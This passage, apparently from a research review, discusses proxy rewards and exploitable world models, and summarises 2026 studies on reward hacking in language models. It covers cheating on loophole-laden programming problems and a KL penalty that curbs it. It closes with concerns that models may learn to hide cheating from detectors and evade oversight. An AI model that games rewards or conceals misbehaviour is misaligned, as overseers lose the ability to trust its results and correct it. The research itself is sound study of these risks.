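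The same problem arises when a planner chooses actions by their predicted results. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a predictive model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. If policies can change over time and the planner can use any of them, every model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the real environment is exploitable. For finite sets of policies, a safe proxy reward is guaranteed to exist, but the paper finds no similar guarantee for predictive models. It does derive a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before errors above a chosen size become possible.

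Supporters of non-agentic AI can accept all this and still argue that it is safer to start with a system that has no goals and add selection only where necessary. But many users want systems that act, and turning a good predictor into an agent may take little extra work.

### Whether differences of degree are enough

If nearly every method has a proxy, it may be more useful to ask how much damage each proxy does. *Correlated Proxies* takes this view. It treats misspecified rewards as nearly unavoidable in complex tasks such as driving, and looks for ways to improve on a trusted policy despite them.

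In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of the responses cheated. A model that cheated more at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. Presenting problems from easy to hard made cheating worse, and so did sampling more responses to each problem. With a better order for the same problems, they could train 96.6% longer before half of the responses cheated.

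Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, added a KL penalty that preserves the model's behaviour under a chosen persona. The penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept the accuracy it had gained from training. Such a reduction matters more to a developer choosing between methods than whether the proxy is unhackable in theory.

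The main objection is that these experiments count only the cheating that researchers can detect. A better order of problems also delays cheating without removing the loophole, so a model trained for longer may still find it. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a cheating detector to the reward can teach a model to hide its cheating. METR raises a related concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry more about catastrophic misalignment, because those models might have learned to evade detection.
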